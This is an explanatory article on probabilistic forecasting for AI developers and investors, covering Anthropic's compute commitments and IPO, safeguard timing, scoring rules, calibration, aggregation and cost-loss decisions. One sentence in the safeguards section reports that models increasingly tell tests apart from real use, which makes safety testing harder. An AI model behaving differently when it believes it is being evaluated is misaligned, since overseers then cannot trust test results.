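# Using probabilistic forecasts in AI strategy and risk management

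## What do AI developers and investors have to decide before they know how AI will progress?

Probabilistic forecasting means assigning a probability to an uncertain event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and later checking many such forecasts against what happened. Meteorologists have done this for decades, and psychologists and intelligence agencies have since tried it on wars, elections and oil prices. Its use in artificial intelligence is newer, and it is awkward because the companies that build AI models and the investors who fund them have to commit themselves well before they know how good the models will become or who will buy them.

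A developer such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains each new model on very large numbers of specialised chips and then uses more of them to run it for customers. This capacity is usually called compute, and it can be measured in chips, electrical power or money. Without knowing how AI will progress, the developer has to decide how much compute to reserve and what protections to have ready before a model becomes dangerous. Investors have to value the company under the same uncertainty.

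### Reserving compute

Building a data centre, or reserving room in one, takes a year or two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the financial risk this creates in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and a company that relied on this projection would order $1 trillion a year of compute. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, the rate at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion, and the company would still owe for the whole order. Amodei thought that even $800 billion of revenue would leave a company with such an order bankrupt.

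He was less worried about the technology than about the customers. He gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance within ten. He didn't know whether the revenue would follow in one year, two, or possibly even five. He sells AI, so his dates deserve some discount, but the risk in the order book doesn't depend on them.

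Such commitments last a long time and are hard to undo. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with much of the spending running through 2045. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, though its contract with SpaceX allows an exit on 90 days' notice from March. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like.

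Ordering too little also costs money, and Anthropic made that error in 2026. By 31 October its run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Steady growth of tenfold a year from $10 billion in January would have put it near $68 billion by then. The company books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had placed most of its orders for 2026 in 2025. It ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term compute at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

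### Preparing safeguards

Developers use safeguards to keep capable models from doing harm. These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what users do, and security around the models' files. Safeguards take time to build and test. A developer wants them in place before it has a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it does not know in advance which model that will be.

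The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is clear. Developers face the same dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The report considers it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

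Developers are also uncertain about the risks from current models. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. Testing has since become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. There is also almost no record from which to estimate how many people would try to use such help, or how many would succeed.

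A developer can loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary after losing some money and frustrating some legitimate biologists, but it cannot undo an attack or take back a model whose files it has already published for anyone to download. Acting early therefore often has only a small downside. However, a useless measure can become entrenched, staying in force for years and occupying staff who could have built a better one. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require.

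### Pricing the companies

Investors who buy shares in an AI developer rely on its guesses about compute and harm, and must also guess what the shares are worth. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. Mint reported that they opened at $111.50 on November 19, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17, so an investor who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the end of the day.

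Such a price depends on events years away. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reported that the valuation Anthropic was seeking before the sale was based partly on its own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028. That forecast was about four times the company's annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and less than two and a half times its run rate at the end of October. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading the share sale, did not expect Anthropic to generate positive free cash flow over a full year until 2030. Cheaper rivals could push model prices down before then. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described investors who doubted that the returns would ever justify the spending and the debt.

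Shareholders in a listed firm have one advantage over the company because they can sell their shares in seconds. This advantage is limited, since any bad news about demand reaches the other shareholders too, and the price falls before most of them can sell.

### From a claim to a question

Any of these decisions may rest on a claim like "AI will soon do research". A developer that believes it orders more chips and introduces safeguards earlier, and an investor who believes it pays more for the developer's shares. But the claim can hardly turn out false, because it gives no date for "soon" and doesn't define "do research". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context, and that forecasters whose predicted event doesn't happen can always say that it nearly did or that it is merely late.

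A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability, or a full distribution, to an outcome that people can later check. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) breaks forecasting into steps: define a question with clear resolution criteria, give a numerical estimate, and evaluate it afterwards. Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling the question, including who settles it and when. The tournaments described below included a question that left very little room for dispute, which asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister, by resignation, a lost vote or any other route, before 1 January 2012.

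The claim about research needs more work. One possible version:

> Before 1 January 2029, will an AI system answer at least five of ten unpublished research questions in machine learning well enough that two of three outside reviewers would accept each of those five results for publication?

The criteria then have to specify the missing details. A named university group picks the ten questions and keeps them secret until the test. The system gets a fixed compute budget and no human help once it starts. The reviewers do not know whether a person or a machine did the work. The group runs the test every December and publishes the reviews. If it never runs the test, the question is void. A forecaster can now answer 40%, or divide the probability among the years to 2029 and the period after, and check the forecast against a yes or no result when the date comes.

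A precise forecasting question can leave out part of what people want to know. For example, a question about whether AI can do research may leave out choosing which problems to study, which many scientists would call the hardest part of research, so anyone who cares about that part needs another question. Key terms in AI forecasting can also be defined in several ways. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere cites a colleague who knows of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as a person at all kinds of tasks). One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and interpret the answers together, but this takes more work, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull.

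Once the question is fixed, forecasters often start with the base rate, the frequency with which events of the same kind have happened before. They have to judge which events count as the same kind. In Sempere's example, a person thinking of founding a startup could look up the success rate of startups, of all new businesses, or of startups founded by friends, or consider their own rate of success at things in life. These rates will differ, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

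Evidence from past AI systems also becomes outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A base rate drawn from two-year-old models is therefore based on systems rather different from current ones. Worse, a forecaster who always predicts no change can have a good record for a long time. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, a forecaster who says roughly 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%.

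### Where the probabilities come from

AI developers and investors can ask domain experts for forecasts, including the engineers who train models, virologists and chip analysts. But Dardaman and Gupta argue that experts tend to gain their standing through reputation, experience and skill at communicating, none of which guarantees accuracy. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts on world politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later pointed out that the study gave the experts no reason to do their best, because there was no public competition and Tetlock had promised them anonymity.

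AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts produced daily forecasts that were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases, and that beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

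The experiments the project ran inside the tournament have probably mattered more than its victory. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. About 45 minutes of training in probability, including the use of base rates, improved accuracy over the whole forecasting year. They then placed the top 2% from the first year, 60 people, in five elite teams.

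These were the first superforecasters, a word that now covers anyone selected for a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. Some of the experts the project consulted thought the group had been lucky and expected its success to end, but it continued. In the second year, the group's error in the first week of a question was a little over half that of untrained people working alone. In the last week, it was about a quarter. It is harder to tell how much of this came from talent and how much from being grouped with other talented people or given a flattering label. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, much shorter than a data-centre lease. Sempere suspects that habits that help over months, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than people think, could mislead over a decade.

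Forecasts can also come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, while Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect forecasts without bets and rank forecasters by their scores. Companies can also run internal markets, and Google's had gathered more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees, according to Dardaman and Gupta.

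The newest source of probability forecasts is the AI forecaster, a language model usually equipped with search and other software. It can answer a thousand questions every morning, which no panel of people will do. Tests on past events can be misleading because the model's training data may include the answers. Organisations often combine sources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, for example, describes panels of experts and skilled forecasters who make predictions about AI progress together.

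### Forecasts, decisions and outcomes

Mellers and colleagues open their paper with a scene from the film *Zero Dark Thirty*. The director of the CIA asks for a yes or no answer on whether Osama bin Laden is living in a certain compound in Pakistan, and his deputy gives a 60% probability. Bin Laden was there, but that doesn't make 60% a poor forecast. Events that a good forecaster puts at 60% should fail to happen four times in ten, and it takes many forecasts to check whether they do. Deciding whether to send soldiers also requires judging how bad it would be to raid the wrong house compared with letting bin Laden escape. Raiding the wrong house would have been a bad outcome, but the decision to raid might still have been right.

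Whether Anthropic ordered too little compute in 2025 depends on how likely slower growth could reasonably have seemed at the time, and on how much idle data centres would have harmed the company. Its shortage of compute and the extra cost of that $5 billion of short-term capacity don't by themselves show that the decision was wrong.

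## How are probability forecasts scored, calibrated and combined?

Forecasting tournaments use a scoring rule, a formula that gives each forecast a penalty based on the stated probability and what happened. They then average the penalties over many questions. Organisers have to choose the rule carefully because forecasters who want a good score will adapt to it.

Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%. A company that based bonuses on this score would therefore reward its staff for exaggerating their confidence.

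A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

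Brier's rule is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

> Brier score = (q − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some papers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) does this and also reverses the sign, so that higher is better. Readers therefore need to check which version each paper uses before comparing scores across papers.

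The proof that the Brier score is proper takes two lines. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, her expected score is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
> = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term of the second line doesn't depend on the forecaster's stated probability, and the second term is zero only when q equals p. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) splits the expected score into the same two terms. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still expects a score of 0.21, because the event is uncertain. Saying 75% instead adds only 0.0025 to her expected score. Chance affects the score on any one question far more than a small error does, so it takes many questions to tell good forecasters apart.

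The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

> Logarithmic score = −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whether or not the event happens. The two rules differ most when a confident forecast turns out wrong. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30. A forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and 4.61, and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and 6.91. The Brier score approaches its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score rises by 2.30 each time the forecast probability is divided by ten. If the forecast was 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are.

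*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four organisations' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinite, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Trinity's was 0.587. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin".

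Selten's objection is weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This error raises her expected penalty by less than 1% on the Brier score, but by a quarter on the logarithmic score. The reason, according to Dimitriadis and colleagues, is that the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the losses of many decision makers whose action thresholds (the probabilities at which they would act) are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to those with thresholds near the two ends. A developer that would delay a model over a 1% chance of mass casualties has a threshold near one end, so the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal to its decision.

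*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a method for constructing many other proper rules. The designer chooses almost any smoothly increasing reward for probabilities up to 50%, and properness determines the rest. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. An organisation should therefore choose its rule before it sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one that ranks a favourite forecaster first. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

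A cruder measure is the share of forecasts that were on the right side of 50%, such as the Good Judgment Project's figure of 86.2%. Reporting honestly doesn't lower a forecaster's expected score under this measure, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%.

### Scoring dates and quantities

Developers also need forecasts of when a model will pass some test, or how large next year's revenue will be. A forecaster can answer such questions with a full distribution, and the usual score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

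> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. At each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral sums these scores over all x.

Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 50% to 2028 and 25% to 2029 as the year in which an AI system first passes a test. The cumulative probabilities are then 25% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2028 and 100% by the end of 2029. If the system passes in 2029, the correct values for those dates are 0, 0 and 1. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the sum of the squared errors, 0.0625 + 0.5625 + 0, or 0.625 years. A rival who put 100% on 2028 would score 1, because the CRPS of a forecast that names a single year is the number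 of years by which it missed. If the system passes in 2028, the rival scores 0 and the first forecaster scores 0.125.

The CRPS is in the units of the question, which makes it easy to read, but the choice of units can affect how forecasters rank. In dollars, a $20 billion error in forecasting a company's revenue counts the same whether the revenue was $30 billion or $300 billion. Scoring the logarithm of revenue instead may change the ranking. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that the logarithmic score gives the same ranking after such a change. The paper also criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of a forecast, however little probability the forecaster put there. For example, a forecaster who gives 50% to 2027 and 50% to 2031 gets a CRPS of 1 whether the event happens in 2027 or in 2029, a year she had ruled out. The paper recommends always reporting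 the logarithmic score as well.

A paper may use the name "Brier score" for a different measure. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 Metaculus questions, including when OpenAI would announce GPT-5 and how many spacecraft would land on the moon in 2025, and tested language models on some of them. Their "Brier score" compares a model's confidence with a figure derived from the Metaculus crowd's last forecast. A low score therefore means the model was about as confident as the crowd, and the crowd may have been wrong.

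### Calibration and discrimination

An average score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. Her probabilities may be systematically too high or too low, which is a failure of calibration. Or she may give similar probabilities to events that happen and events that don't, which is a failure of discrimination. The average Brier score splits into these two parts and a third that the forecaster can't influence:

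> Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate miscalibration and discrimination, analysts group forecasts that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in the group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate r, the share of all the events that happened. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which is largest when half of the events happen.

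Suppose a developer asks three forecasters how likely each of 100 new models is to have a certain dangerous capability, and 30 of the models turn out to have it. Anna says 30% for every model. Ben splits the models into two halves and says 10% for each model in the first half and 50% for each in the second. The capability turns up in 5 models in the first half and 25 in the second. Carla uses the same halves as Ben but says 0% and 70%.

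| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Carla | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the developer decide which models to test first. Carla's are badly calibrated, but she still does better than Anna because she knows which half of the models is more worrying.

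Real forecasters also differ in calibration and discrimination. In the solar flare comparison, the American agency NOAA scored 0.144, which is 0.006 for miscalibration, minus 0.073 for discrimination, plus 0.211 for uncertainty. The Korean agency was almost as well calibrated, at 0.007, but its discrimination was only 0.035. Trinity College Dublin discriminated better than the Korean agency, at 0.052, but came last because its miscalibration was 0.034.

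The uncertainty term also makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. A score of 0.10 on one set can show less skill than 0.20 on another. If only 5% of the events in the first set happened, a forecaster who said 5% every time would have scored 0.0475, which is better than 0.10. If half the events in the second set happened, 0.20 shows some skill, because saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The fairest comparison is with the score from always forecasting the base rate for the same questions, though this is a demanding standard because nobody knows the exact base rate until the questions have resolved.

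Measuring calibration also involves some judgment. Few forecasters use exactly the same number often, so analysts usually group nearby forecasts, such as those from 60% to 70%. Different groupings can give noticeably different results. Dimitriadis and colleagues cite a warning that analysts can skew the results through their choice of groups, deliberately or by accident, and recommend isotonic regression. This method uses the data to set the groups, on the assumption that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones.

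### Correcting forecasts with past results

Carla's errors are easy to fix by recalibration, which means fitting a correction to past forecasts and applying it to new ones. If her 0% forecasts come true 10% of the time and her 70% forecasts 50% of the time, the developer can replace 0% with 10% and 70% with 50%, which gives the same forecasts as Ben's. Recalibration can't help Anna tell the models apart, because she gives them all the same number and they would all still share one number after the correction.

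Isotonic regression can also produce a correction, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency in its group. Platt scaling is less flexible. It converts the probability to odds, the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and takes the logarithm:

> corrected log odds = a × log odds + b

The number b shifts all forecasts up or down. If b is zero, the formula raises the odds to the power a. An a above 1 then moves forecasts away from 50%, which suits underconfident forecasters, and an a below 1 moves them towards 50%.

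In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tried such corrections on an AI forecaster they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by language models. They fitted each correction once on the other questions in the same test and once on a separate collection. They also tried Platt scaling with *a* fixed at about 1.73, a value from theoretical work, which required no fitting. The scores below are Brier scores, and the uncorrected average scored 0.1140.

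| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the same test | Fitted on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | not tried | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Isotonic regression lost most of its benefit when it was fitted on data from elsewhere, with the gain falling from 0.0043 to 0.0006. Platt scaling kept more of its benefit, and it did better with the fixed value than with the one fitted on other questions. The system's developers ran these tests themselves on a single benchmark, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The pattern is expected, though, because a flexible correction can fit quirks of the old data that don't recur.

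The danger is greatest with few questions. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster has said 90% five times. There is a 41% chance that at least one of the five events doesn't happen, in which case a correction fitted to her record would cut her 90% forecasts to 80% or less. With ten such forecasts, there is a 7% chance that three or more of the events don't happen. Isotonic regression can be worse, because if none of the events she rated least likely has happened so far, it changes all those forecasts to 0%, and the logarithmic score becomes infinite the next time such an event happens.

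A developer that asks its staff 20 questions about AI a year will therefore have little data for fitting a correction. The forecasters may also change while the data are being collected. People who learn that they have been underconfident may start giving more extreme probabilities, which the old correction would then push too far. An AI forecaster may get a new underlying model every few months, with different biases. A correction that uses one number fixed in advance, or no correction at all, will often be safer.

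### Combining several forecasts

Organisations usually have several forecasts of the same event, and aggregation combines them into one. If three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%, the mean is 73.3% and the median, the middle forecast, is 70%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9 to 1. Their product is 31.5, and its cube root gives combined odds of 3.16 to 1, or a probability of about 76%. Extremising then moves the result further from 50%. Raising the combined odds to the power 1.5 gives 5.61 to 1, or about 85%.

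| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Second person, 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Third person, 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Mean, 73.3% | 0.071 | 0.538 | 0.31 | 1.32 |
| Median, 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 76% | 0.058 | 0.577 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
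| Extremised, 85% | 0.023 | 0.720 | 0.16 | 1.89 |

A single event can't show which combination method is best, because the highest probability scores best if the event happens and the lowest scores best if it doesn't. Over many similar events, the extremised forecast of 85% gets a better average Brier score than the plain 76% only if more than about 80% of the events happen.

The mean forecast is, however, guaranteed to score at least as well as a forecaster picked at random does on average. The three individual Brier scores average 0.087 if the event happens and 0.553 if it doesn't, and the mean forecast's score is 0.0156 lower, and so better, in both cases. This gain equals the variance of the three forecasts, so it grows as the forecasters disagree more. The mean won't necessarily beat the best forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

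The methods differ most when one forecast is far from the rest. If the 90% forecast were 0.1% instead, the median would be 60%, the mean 43% and the geometric mean of odds 13%. That 13% may well be the best of the three estimates if the third person has seen a test result that the others haven't, but the median is much safer if she misread the question or made a typo.

Organisations can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. If the third forecaster in the original example gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the weighted mean is 77.5%. These weights can be hard to estimate. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) notes that complex models need more data than human experts usually supply, and that without enough data, simple averages are generally thought to do better.

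Alur and colleagues averaged their AI forecaster's predictions with prediction-market prices, which beat both sources on one set of questions but not on another. On 1,610 questions from a busy market, the price alone had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI forecaster 0.126. A weighted average, with about two-thirds of the weight on the price, scored 0.106, so adding the AI forecaster helped even though it was less accurate than the price. On the market questions in ForecastBench, the AI forecaster scored 0.075 and the price 0.097, and the weighted average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI forecaster alone. The best weight for the AI forecaster on these questions could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00, which suggests that there was too little data to estimate it precisely.

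When Alur and colleagues ran their AI forecaster ten times on each ForecastBench question, the choice among simple averages hardly mattered. A random single run scored 0.1182 (lower is better), the mean of the ten runs 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest runs 0.1142. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs. They then had a language model read the reasoning from all ten runs and make its own final forecast. This scored worse than the simple averages, at 0.1168, because the model gave outliers too much weight. A version that looked up the facts on which the runs disagreed, and changed the mean only when it was highly confident, scored 0.1125.

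In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) studied why combining forecasts helps, using forecasts by thousands of people in the Good Judgment Project. Their model attributes a forecaster's errors to bias, noise and missing information. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and some more complex methods also reduced bias and made better use of what different people knew. If forecasters disagree because each knows something different, a simple average dilutes their knowledge as if it were noise.

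The project's best method beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by 60%, but that gap reflects differences between the forecasters as well as the method.

### When extremising helps and when it harms

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of human forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 99%, a forecast can be at most one point too high but many points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. This affects the median much less.

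The other reason, which also affects the median, is that sensible forecasters know they have seen only part of the evidence and so give less extreme probabilities. Each may be right to say 60%, but someone who had seen all their evidence could be far more confident. In the model Baron and colleagues use, this caution multiplies a forecaster's log odds by some fraction, and extremising reverses it. The power of 1.5 in the worked example would be right if every forecaster had shrunk her log odds to two-thirds of their proper size.

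How far to go depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each sees a piece of evidence that makes the event twice as likely to happen as not, so each forecasts two-thirds. If they saw the same piece of evidence, the combined forecast should still be two-thirds, but if they saw independent pieces, the odds multiply to 4 to 1 and it should be four-fifths. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses the same two figures to illustrate the range. By this reasoning, the forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% would combine to 97% if the three people had started at even odds and shared no evidence. If they shared most of their evidence, even 85% would be too high.

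For this reason, *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a closely collaborating team needs little extremising, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. A developer's own staff are mostly like the collaborating team. Suppose three engineers read the same test report and each correctly concludes that a model has an 80% chance of passing some threshold. Extremising their average by raising the odds to the power 1.5 turns 80% into 89%. This worsens the long-run average Brier score from 0.160 to 0.168 and makes the developer more confident without any new evidence. Agreement from ten more colleagues who had read the same report wouldn't justify the 89% either, but agreement from an outside virologist who had seen different evidence might.

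Extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction. The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, but forecasters may have started from a different probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30%, because it is further from the 10% that people would have given without any evidence. Suppose several forecasters with separate evidence give an average 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 lowers the forecast to 22%, while extremising from the 10% base rate by the same power raises it to 46%.

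The difference is serious for rare dangers. If advisers with separate evidence put a risk at 5% and its base rate is 1%, the usual formula lowers their forecast to about 1%, even though every adviser put the risk above the base rate. Extremising from the base rate gives about 11%. A new danger from AI may have no agreed base rate, which makes it hard to tell even whether to raise or lower the forecast.

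Extremising cut the AI forecaster's average score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger reduction than averaging ten runs had produced. By the argument above, the runs should have needed little extremising, because they used the same language model and search tools and so presumably shared a great deal of information. Alur and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way language models hedge. The models tend to give 60% to events that should get 85%, and 95% when the answer is already certain. Extremising corrected this tendency, so it would have helped a single run as well. It also improved human superforecasters' predictions on the same benchmark. The best power for them was 1.72, though the researchers found that value after the answers were known.

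Baron and colleagues also found groups whose best power was below 1, presumably because their forecasts were already much too extreme. Extremising these groups' average forecasts would have made them worse, and the right correction was to move them towards 50%.

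## How does a probability become a decision?

Suppose a developer's forecasters estimate an 8% chance that someone will misuse a new model in a way that costs the company $40 million. A $2 million safeguard would prevent this. The misuse probably won't happen, but the developer should still buy the safeguard, because an 8% chance of losing $40 million is an expected loss of $3.2 million, which is more than the safeguard costs.

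### When to pay for protection

Meteorologists have used a simple model for such choices since the early twentieth century. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the company loses L if the event happens and pays nothing if it doesn't. In millions of dollars, the example looks like this:

| | Misuse happens | No misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 2 | 2 |
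| Go without | 40 | 0 |

If the event has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average. Protection is therefore the cheaper choice when

> pL > C, or p > C/L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent. The safeguard is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above that threshold. Here the threshold is $2 million divided by $40 million, or 5%. If the probability is 8%, the expected loss without the safeguard is $3.2 million, which is $1.2 million more than the safeguard costs.

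A developer that follows this rule will often seem to have wasted its money. If it buys 25 safeguards, each against an event with an 8% probability, about 23 of those events will never happen. If managers treat those 23 purchases as mistakes, they will raise the probability threshold for buying safeguards and eventually suffer one of the large losses.

Low thresholds are common in other fields. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists estimated ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He also compares yes-or-no and probability forecasts of rain five days ahead. With the yes-or-no forecast, users with a ratio near 0.3 saved up to 40% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 saved nothing. With probabilities, each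 user could apply their own threshold, and all did better.

Forecasters who only tell managers that they "don't expect misuse" are therefore withholding the most useful part of their forecast, the probability. Nelson and Winter (1960) concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that better communication could make forecasts more valuable even if the predictions didn't improve.

The hardest number to settle is often L, the loss that protection would prevent. If the safeguard stops only half of the harm, L is $20 million and the threshold rises to 10%, so a probability of 8% no longer justifies the purchase. If the misuse would also do $360 million of damage to people outside the company, and the developer counts that damage as its own loss, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Two people who agree on the forecast can therefore disagree about whether to buy the safeguard because they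 count different losses.

Richardson points out that the rule also assumes the user cares only about average expense over the long run. The dollar amount of a loss that would bankrupt the company understates the harm, so the developer should use a larger L. The forecasts must be calibrated too. If events that a forecaster puts at 4% happen 8% of the time, a developer that uses her forecasts without adjusting them will go without a safeguard it should have bought.

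### How much to buy

Other decisions are about quantity. Suppose a newspaper seller buys each copy for $1, sells it for $4 and can't return the copies left over. Running out costs her $3 of lost profit per missing copy, and each unsold copy costs her $1. If she has already ordered q copies, one more is worth ordering as long as

> P(demand > q) × shortage cost > P(demand ≤ q) × surplus cost

The two sides become equal, and she should stop, when

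> P(demand ≤ q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

In her case this is 3/4, so she should order up to the 75th percentile of her demand forecast. If she thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 copies, she orders 175. Suppose she could sell each copy for only $1.25. A missing copy would then cost her 25 cents, so the ratio would be 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and she would order 120. Her best guess of demand is 150 in both cases, but ordering 150 would be right only if shortages and surpluses cost the same.

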